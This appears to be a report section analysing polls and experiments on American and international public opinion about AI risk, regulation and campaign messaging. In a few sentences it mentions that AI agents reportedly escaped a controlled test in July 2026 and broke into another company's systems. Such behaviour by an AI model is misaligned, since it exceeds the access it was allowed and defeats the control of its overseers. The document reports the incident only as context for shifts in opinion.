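Polls conflict on whether younger or older people view AI more negatively. ABC found that 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older, and AP-NORC also found that young people were more concerned about AI's pace. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share more concerned than excited rose from 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, also found that the youngest group was the most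 optimistic.

The way pollsters find respondents may explain part of this. AP-NORC and Ipsos use probability panels, which pollsters build by inviting people chosen at random. The AI Policy Institute and Blue Rose used online panels of volunteers. Young people who volunteer for online surveys may like technology more than other young people do, and weighting the sample by age cannot correct for that. The questions also differed, but on this point the probability panels deserve more trust.

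Class affects the use of AI more clearly than it affects support for regulating it. The Greek Courier (2026) reports that, among voters in the NBC poll, 77 percent of professional managers had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 50 percent of blue-collar workers and 30 percent of retirees. More educated people were less hostile to AI. In Britain too, 25 percent of university graduates were excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of people who had left education early, but 63 percent of graduates and 72 percent of non-graduates were concerned. ABC found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality.

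People's expectations about jobs may matter more to their views of AI than class, age or party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, in which people who thought AI was about to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Views did not closely follow age or party, though AP-NORC found a stronger partisan pattern a week later.

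### Changes since 2023

Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. OpenAI released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so many people probably first heard of it between that survey and the next. Pew Research Center (2026) conducted the latest survey with 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. In it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

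Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on annual surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Although the overall share ended near where it began, the share among adults aged 18 to 29 rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) describes the same trend.

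Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

The British report claims that support for regulation has risen steadily. It cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, in which support rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2024–25, and treats its own figure of 85 percent as a continuation of that trend. But the 85 percent figure comes from a different organization's survey, which asked a different question, and the change in wording could account for much of the 13-point increase.

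All these changes came before the security incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test in July and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher publicly left Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

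A rise of three points could be chance, because the difference between two samples of that size has a margin of error of nearly four points, and weighting makes it larger. Even if the rise was real, the poll cannot separate the effect of the hacking from that of the resignation and the companies' own warnings. ABC found the parties roughly level on trust to handle AI in April and the Democrats seven points ahead in October, but there was also an election campaign in between. The incidents probably changed opinion a little at most. They could still have mattered a great deal to politicians, since a focusing event can put an issue on the agenda when most people already hold the relevant view.

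### How much AI mattered to voters

The lower rows of this table explain why the large majorities in the upper rows put limited pressure on politicians before the midterm elections.

| What people said | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for government | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% |
| The federal government is doing too little to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | About 67% |
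| AI is very important to my vote | Pew, published October 2026 | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (open question) | Gallup, September 2026 | 1%, tied for 19th |

The 44 percent comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), in which registered voters rated each issue on a list. The economy came first at 84 percent. AI was very important to 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those who supported Republicans. It ranked 9th for the first group and 12th for the second. This 20-point gap is much wider than the gaps on most safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A Republican politician may therefore find that most Republican voters favor a safety rule but relatively few would blame him or her for voting against it.

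People answer Gallup's question in their own words, and Gallup has no separate category for AI. From March to September 2026, answers about the advancement of computers and technology never exceeded 1 percent, or about a dozen people in a sample of 1,200, the size Gallup (2026) used in July. In September, 18 other categories drew more than 1 percent, and technology tied with another 15, including crime, education and abortion. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but unemployment also drew only 1 percent.

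Other polls show the same order. When Pew asked voters in September what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29 percent named an economic issue, 9 percent government ethics and 7 percent immigration, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026*. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities. The day before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

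Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The abortion result is also a reason not to read too much into Gallup's 1 percent, since few politicians would conclude that voters are indifferent to abortion. But abortion has large organizations on both sides that can turn out committed voters, and AI regulation has far fewer.

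### How wording changes the result

ABC found that 57 percent of respondents called AI bad for society, but Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent called its effect negative, and Gallup found that 39 percent said it did more harm than good. Most of the difference is probably due to how many people took neither side. Nearly all of ABC's respondents chose good or bad, while half of Reuters/Ipsos' respondents were unsure or gave no answer, and 52 percent of Gallup's said AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

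Questions about extinction produce an even wider range. In ABC's poll, 33 percent saw a "high risk". In a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, 2026, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one, Blaze News (2026) reports. A campaigner could truthfully cite 17, 37 or 63 percent from that question, depending on which answers they added together.

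For the choice between a broad coalition and a principled position, the most important wording effects concern slowing or halting AI development.

| Question | Poll | For slowing or halting |
|---|---|---|
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show control? (agree or disagree) | AI Policy Institute | 82% |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
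| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos | 55% |
| Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Politico | 48% |
| The same temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards? | AI Policy Institute | 21% |

When asked to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on AI more powerful than today's systems, 66 percent chose the standards. The CBS poll also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. The overwhelming support in the first row for something close to a ban on superintelligence may partly reflect how the question was asked, since people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements and respondents were offered no alternative. That statement was also narrower, covering only AI smarter than humans. A group that wants a ban can fairly say that most people prefer one to having no rules, but a legislator with a standards bill available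 has little reason to think a ban would be more popular.

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. The wording of the question about mandatory standards inflated the margin. It paired the standards with specific protections against biological weapons and loss of control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which is not how most opponents of regulation would put their case. A majority still favored oversight in a fairer comparison, with 69 percent choosing safety review and 19 percent choosing a focus on AI's opportunities.

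In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, a majority chose stricter AI rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms. Opponents of regulation often make a similar argument, that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Reuters/Ipsos later found that 73 percent thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent thought the opposite.

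This is good evidence that hearing the China argument once, in a sentence, does not reverse public opinion. But people do care about staying ahead of China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead, and most people told CBS that the country must develop AI faster than China does. Politicians who mention only safety or only China can therefore find a poll to support them. The result could also change if one side in a campaign advertised heavily about China.

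### The dispute over the Blue Rose survey

In slides published in March 2026, Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system that already favors the rich. In one question, 58 percent wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. Another 20 percent preferred incentives for companies to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if the companies profit while eliminating American jobs.

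The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster technological progress, calls the survey a Democratic messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* and objects to several of its methods.

ITIF is right that the question about workers presents a false choice, because a government could both encourage innovation and help people who lose their jobs. Forced choices are useful when a legislature faces the same choice, as it might between mandatory and voluntary testing. This question's second option included a consequence that almost nobody would want, so the 58 percent result is weak evidence of support for any actual bill.

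ITIF also objects that the slides mix general anger about prices with worries about AI. This objection is strong because the slides contain questions about affordability and about AI, but none about whether people connect the two. The opening summary also says that 57 percent of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, but the only 57 percent result in the slides that fits is about the pace of AI.

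The complaint about priming is weaker. ITIF says that Blue Rose introduced the idea of a rigged economy before measuring people's views, then treated the 64 percent who agreed as confirmation. That figure came from a separate survey of 6,265 people in December 2025. Respondents could also choose the opposite view, that America is mostly fair for people who work hard, and 26 percent did. The language about a stacked deck frames the slides for their readers, and there is no sign that respondents saw it before answering.

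ITIF then accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69 percent who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and burying a balanced result, that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, and neither is in the opening summary. The slide also has a second question on optimism, about AI's long-term effect on society, which 18 percent answered optimistically and 39 percent pessimistically. ITIF omits this question and says that the 44–41 split "reflects actual public sentiment", which is the same selective quotation it accuses Blue Rose of.

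Finally, ITIF objects to a sample advertisement in the slides, which says AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports the number, and the slides give no source for it. Blue Rose includes the script in a section on which videos most increase support for Democrats, so ITIF is also right about the purpose of the work. But an exaggerated advertisement does not invalidate people's answers to other questions.

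ITIF has its own interest in the argument. It argues that technology which raises productivity also raises living standards, and it calls the poll "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda", though it accepts that public anxieties about AI are real. Polls by other organizations are the best check on both. AP-NORC, ABC and Quinnipiac all found widespread concern about workers and jobs, which supports Blue Rose's general finding. Blue Rose's claim that voters want AI policy to be economic populism on a grand scale depends much more on the wording of its own poll.

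### Knowledge, stability and cost

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 70 percent of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but their answers to other polls suggest less certainty. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 percent thought both were likely. The two beliefs are not strictly contradictory, but many respondents had probably not thought about how they fit together.

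Polls about a general aim also don't show which law people want. When the AI Policy Institute asked about an off switch, 86 percent agreed, but the question did not specify a mechanism. The switch might be a control built into the chips, a power to cut off access to a model, or a plan to shut down the data center. Each would need a different law and face different opponents.

Poll answers can also shift with small changes to a question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with AI safety rules. In the Blue Rose slides, 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent were concerned about losing a job for any reason, which includes AI. Even results that stay steady over time, such as Pew's, do not prove that individuals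 have firm views, because people who become more worried can cancel out people who become less worried.

Polls provide the least information about what people would personally give up for the AI policies they support. The 80 percent in Gallup's 2025 survey who wanted safety rules accepted slower AI development, and the majority in Change Research's poll accepted a risk to America's lead, but those sacrifices would fall mostly on companies or the country as a whole. Blue Rose asked how to fund a program for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and offered a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, which 49 percent preferred, or a tax on people with more than $50 million, which 27 percent preferred. Hardly any respondents would have paid either tax. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, and some of them might oppose a safety rule that made a product they use more expensive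 or took it away.

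## Experiments on policy preferences, arguments and willingness to act

Poll respondents can support both safety and innovation because they respond to each statement separately. In a conjoint experiment, people must choose between two proposals with randomly varied features, and researchers repeat this with new pairs until they have thousands of choices.

A single choice is hard to interpret because someone who picks an international policy focused on safety over a national policy focused on innovation could be responding to either difference. But because the features vary at random, the safety policies as a group are international about as often as the innovation policies are. If people pick the safety policies more often, the focus on safety must be the reason.

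Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features, with two possible values for each:

- Its purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Its authors were government authorities or technology firms.
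- It applied at the national or the international level.

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

The main measure is the marginal mean, which for a feature $k$ with the value $l$ is

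$$\text{MM}_l = E[Y_i \mid X_k = l]$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the respondent chose proposal $i$ and 0 if not. The marginal mean for safety is the share of safety proposals that people chose. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that nobody cared about would have a marginal mean of 50 percent for both its values.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. This 12-point gap was roughly four times the gap between government and private authorship, or between international and national rules. It understates the preference for safety because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time.

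So about 40 percent of those choices went to innovation. Some respondents probably chose based on the other features, and some were not paying attention. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed.

### Differences between countries and groups

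The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in India and China, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but those in the two leading AI powers did not. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. An American campaign for an AI treaty therefore could not count on a public preference for international rules, though there is no sign that it would face a preference for national ones.

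Respondents in the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules. Across all seven countries, people preferred that government write the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should write them for AI at work.

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favor government authorship more strongly than people on the right, but they found no such difference. Ideology did not predict general support for AI regulation either. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, put more weight on safety.

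This null result does not contradict the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the 2026 polls, because the experiment measured ideology, not party affiliation. It used three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Republicans could reject AI rules because Trump does, even if free-market beliefs alone would not lead them to. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used voting intention in its analysis of a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. It found that support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with political alignment. The study modeled which answers go together, so it cannot show that politics caused anyone's view, but it is a reason not to treat AI as an issue outside politics.

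Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others did, but favored government authorship more strongly. If affluent people have more influence on policy, as Gilens and Page argued, legislators may hear a preference for safety that is weaker than the general public's.

The experiment is less informative about catastrophic risk, which was not one of its three fields. "People's safety" could mean protection from an autonomous weapon or from a manager's scheduling software. The proposals also had no stated cost, sponsor or opponents, and respondents had to choose one of them. The forced choice is less of a concern, because even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the middle of the scale. But a legislator deciding between mandatory audits and a ban on AI companions for children would learn only that both should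 emphasize safety. A conjoint that compared audits, liability and a ban, each at a stated cost, would be much more useful for predicting which bills could pass.

### Speeches about AI and signatures on a petition

Preferences affect politicians mainly when people act on them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political speeches about AI and automation make people more willing to act, using a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

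The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

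All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. Later they could support one of three petitions, which matched the speeches, or none. The table shows each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with no speech.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition | US only | Germany only | Italy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
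| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Without any speech, 64 percent wanted intervention, and the pessimistic speech raised the figure to about 71 percent. But this increase did not clearly lead to support for particular policies. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar small amounts after all three speeches, including the optimistic one. Perhaps any speech about AI reminds people that government could act, and they then choose the policies they already liked.

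According to the paper's abstract, politicizing AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization". The table supports a narrower claim made in the paper's introduction, that only the speeches that were not pessimistic reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect, and when each country was analyzed separately, the reductions were statistically significant only in the United States. This matters because advocates of AI regulation would normally give something like the pessimistic speech, and the experiment provides no evidence that it discourages people from signing.

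The comparison with no speech is also flawed, because people who read a speech had to do extra work and pass a quiz, which might have made some of them less patient with a petition. It is fairer to compare the three groups of readers with one another, since they all did this work. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one.

#### From willingness to signing

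Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey they received a Change.org link to the petition they had chosen, and 320 people signed. That is about 3 percent of the sample, or one in 15 of those who had said they would sign.

The delay probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers had wanted to show the link immediately after people chose a petition, but the polling company did not allow it. Some people may also have disliked leaving their names on a public site, although the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed. Even so, signing took a few clicks, much less effort than phoning a senator's office or attending a hearing, and people had just read the petition's title and stated their support.

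People who favored AI were the least likely to follow through. The optimistic petition attracted a little over a quarter of those willing to sign in the group that read no speech, but only 12 percent of the actual signatures. The pessimistic petition received 36 percent and the balanced one 52 percent. The researchers could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so it is unknown whether any speech changed how many people actually signed. The effects in the table are on what people said they would do.

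Battiston and colleagues calculate that this signing rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That is much too optimistic, because no campaign can survey every American about AI and then send each of them a link. The 3 percent rate is more useful as a reason for caution about polls in which large shares of people say they would call a legislator or change their vote over AI.

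#### Whether the result still holds

The survey ended just before the 2024 presidential election, when the main parties hardly mentioned AI. The researchers argued that their results partly explained this silence, because speeches on AI did not divide people into opposing camps and parties looking for a divisive issue therefore had little to gain from it. American campaigns in 2026 were quite different, with super PACs on both sides and many advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, so this explanation is out of date, at least in the United States.

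The effect on petitions may be out of date too. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from the 29 percent of respondents who had no clear opinion about AI's effect on jobs. Two years of news about AI have probably shrunk that group, leaving fewer people for a balanced speech to discourage. The speeches also came from a politician with no party, whereas an American voter in late 2026 would more likely hear them from a Democrat or a Republican. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since the security incidents of summer 2026. Until someone does, the safest findings to rely on are the gap between saying and signing, which has little to do with AI, and the lack of evidence that the pessimistic speech backfired.

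### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

The speeches in that experiment were about jobs, but many AI safety groups care most about catastrophe. Some of their critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased software and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. They published their hypotheses in advance.

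The experiments randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

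The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount that could have been chance in the third.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and clearly insignificant. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on this measure mixed and conclude that there is no consistent distraction, which seems right.

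People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read, but they rated the two about equally on how much they would matter if they happened. It is odd to rate human extinction about as important as misinformation, which suggests that many respondents did not read the scale literally.

Critics who worry about distraction may be thinking more of legislatures and funders than of newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Even if readers can become more worried about both kinds of risk at once, a committee with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose, and public surveys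 can't show which bill it would drop.

### Tests of which messages work best

Campaigners usually want to know which of several messages to use. Their tests of this are weaker than the academic experiments, and each measures something different.

#### A ranking of 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The stated purpose was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

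The method was maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. The advantage over rating scales is that people can't rate every message highly.

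Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, whose scores also varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Selecting the messages at random makes the ranking fair, but the experiment lacked a control group that saw no message and didn't measure what people did afterwards. The scores only compare the messages with each other, so the ranking could have been the same whether all 18 would have moved people to act or none would. The ranking also depends on the wording of only three messages per theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about AI as a therapist, and without it the theme would have averaged about zero. Better wording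 might also have raised the score for existential risk.

In the foundation's own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first because it describes a worry people already have, without giving them a reason to contact a legislator.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score of existential risk by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates in the case of AI. Their search data fit the third explanation best. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the main public warnings about extinction and rose in August 2025, during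 news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. But that was one heavily publicized case, and searching for a subject doesn't show that people are willing to act on it.

#### Arguments that AI could destroy humanity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked whether arguments that AI poses an extreme risk change people's estimates of that risk. Its post *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. The group does not say in the post whether it assigned the arguments at random, and it calls the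 work "a small and scrappy poll".

In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 points from 24 percent. Even this may overstate the persuasion, because people who answered with a slider could change their estimate by failing to set it to the same spot twice.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on people's own judgment of what they find compelling, including the Seismic Foundation's, because a message can score well without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

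The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the post suggested a likely reason. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, and many respondents had started with a higher number, so the figure may have reassured them. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or species ranked lower. But with about 45 people per argument, the exact order deserves little weight.

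#### A real incident in place of a warning

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran them in two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences raise or lower their support.

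In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risk no longer seemed like scaremongering to participants afterwards.

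This is plausible but weakly supported. Engagious reports no random assignment, number of participants or client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The second groups might have reacted differently because of any of these changes, or because they contained different people.

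In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A bill's sponsor may therefore not need to convince voters of the danger that motivated it. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

#### Quotations and candidates

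*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preempting state AI laws. In one part of the survey, the institute asked people to react to statements by five public figures without naming the speakers. It randomized the order of the quotations so that an earlier one could not consistently affect reactions to a later one.

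| Unnamed source | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

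This part of the survey randomized the order of the quotations but did not randomly assign people to different messages, so it measured how many people agreed with each statement and could not show whether reading it changed anyone's mind. The quotations also differ in the strength of their claims, as well as in their attitude to AI. The pope's is easy to accept, since hardly anyone thinks builders of AI should ignore justice, while Hawley's and Andreessen's are much stronger claims. It is fair to conclude that criticism of AI on behalf of workers was more popular than sweeping praise for it. None of the five quotations in the report mentions extinction, so the results don't show how people would respond to that message.

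The survey also included an experiment that randomly assigned each person a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, including with their own party's voters. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on the other two positions, but those in the six states the institute surveyed more heavily were more negative.

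Toscano and Stone advise readers to treat the answers about changing votes skeptically, and the petition experiment is a good reason to do so. Random assignment makes comparisons between the positions credible. But the candidates had no qualities besides their positions, and real voters also consider prices, immigration and whether they like the candidate.

### Extinction or nearer harms

The tests seem to conflict. Headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction, but the Seismic Foundation found extinction the least compelling of six subjects. Arguments for extreme risk barely changed people's views in the AI Impacts polls, while a description of a real hacking incident apparently changed conservatives' views a great deal.

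The studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people's beliefs about a risk changed, and a belief can change without becoming anyone's main reason to act. The Seismic Foundation asked which of six messages was best, and the worst could still be better than no message. Neither study is enough to show that extinction messages work or that they backfire.

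The size of the catastrophe also seems to matter less than how easily people can picture it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did better than messages about existential risk. The Institute for Family Studies found that 70 percent of voters would impose major penalties on a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for penalties was about the same for near and catastrophic harms, perhaps because each scenario had a company to blame and a definite event, which extinction scenarios usually lack.

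Appeals to authority did poorly in both tests that used them. Expert opinion was the weakest argument in the AI Impacts polls, and warnings from company chiefs failed with conservatives in the Engagious groups. Neither test is strong enough evidence alone, but the two had similar results despite using different methods about two years apart. A campaign that relies on lists of worried scientists should probably test that approach before spending much on it.

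None of these tests can settle the disagreement about which messages would lead people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that jobs and children would mobilize more people than extinction would. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to messages about jobs, children, extinction or an unrelated subject, then counting how many contacted a legislator. Extinction might do badly with the average person and still produce the most committed volunteers. An average score across 1,063 people would not reveal those volunteers, and since only 3 percent of people signed even an easy petition, a small committed group could matter more than the average.

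### Why persuasion in a survey may not last

Among these researchers, only Battiston and colleagues report surveying the same people again. They reached 2,991 of their respondents in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey. By then, the groups that had read different speeches no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any specific policy. The smaller sample would have made a weak effect hard to detect, and the American election and the fall of the German government had happened between the surveys. Still, the simplest explanation is that people forgot the speech, which was three paragraphs long and attributed to a fictional politician.

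The other tests measured people's reactions right after they saw a message, usually without a reply from the other side. The exception is the first AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Forty people are too few for a precise estimate, but the reversal suggests that a small gain could easily be lost once opponents start to advertise.

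Engagious tested an opposing script, which promised that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and participants found most of it unbelievable. This is weak evidence about how a real campaign would perform, because opponents of regulation would probably talk about China or the cost of compliance instead. Some conservative men in the same focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if America did.

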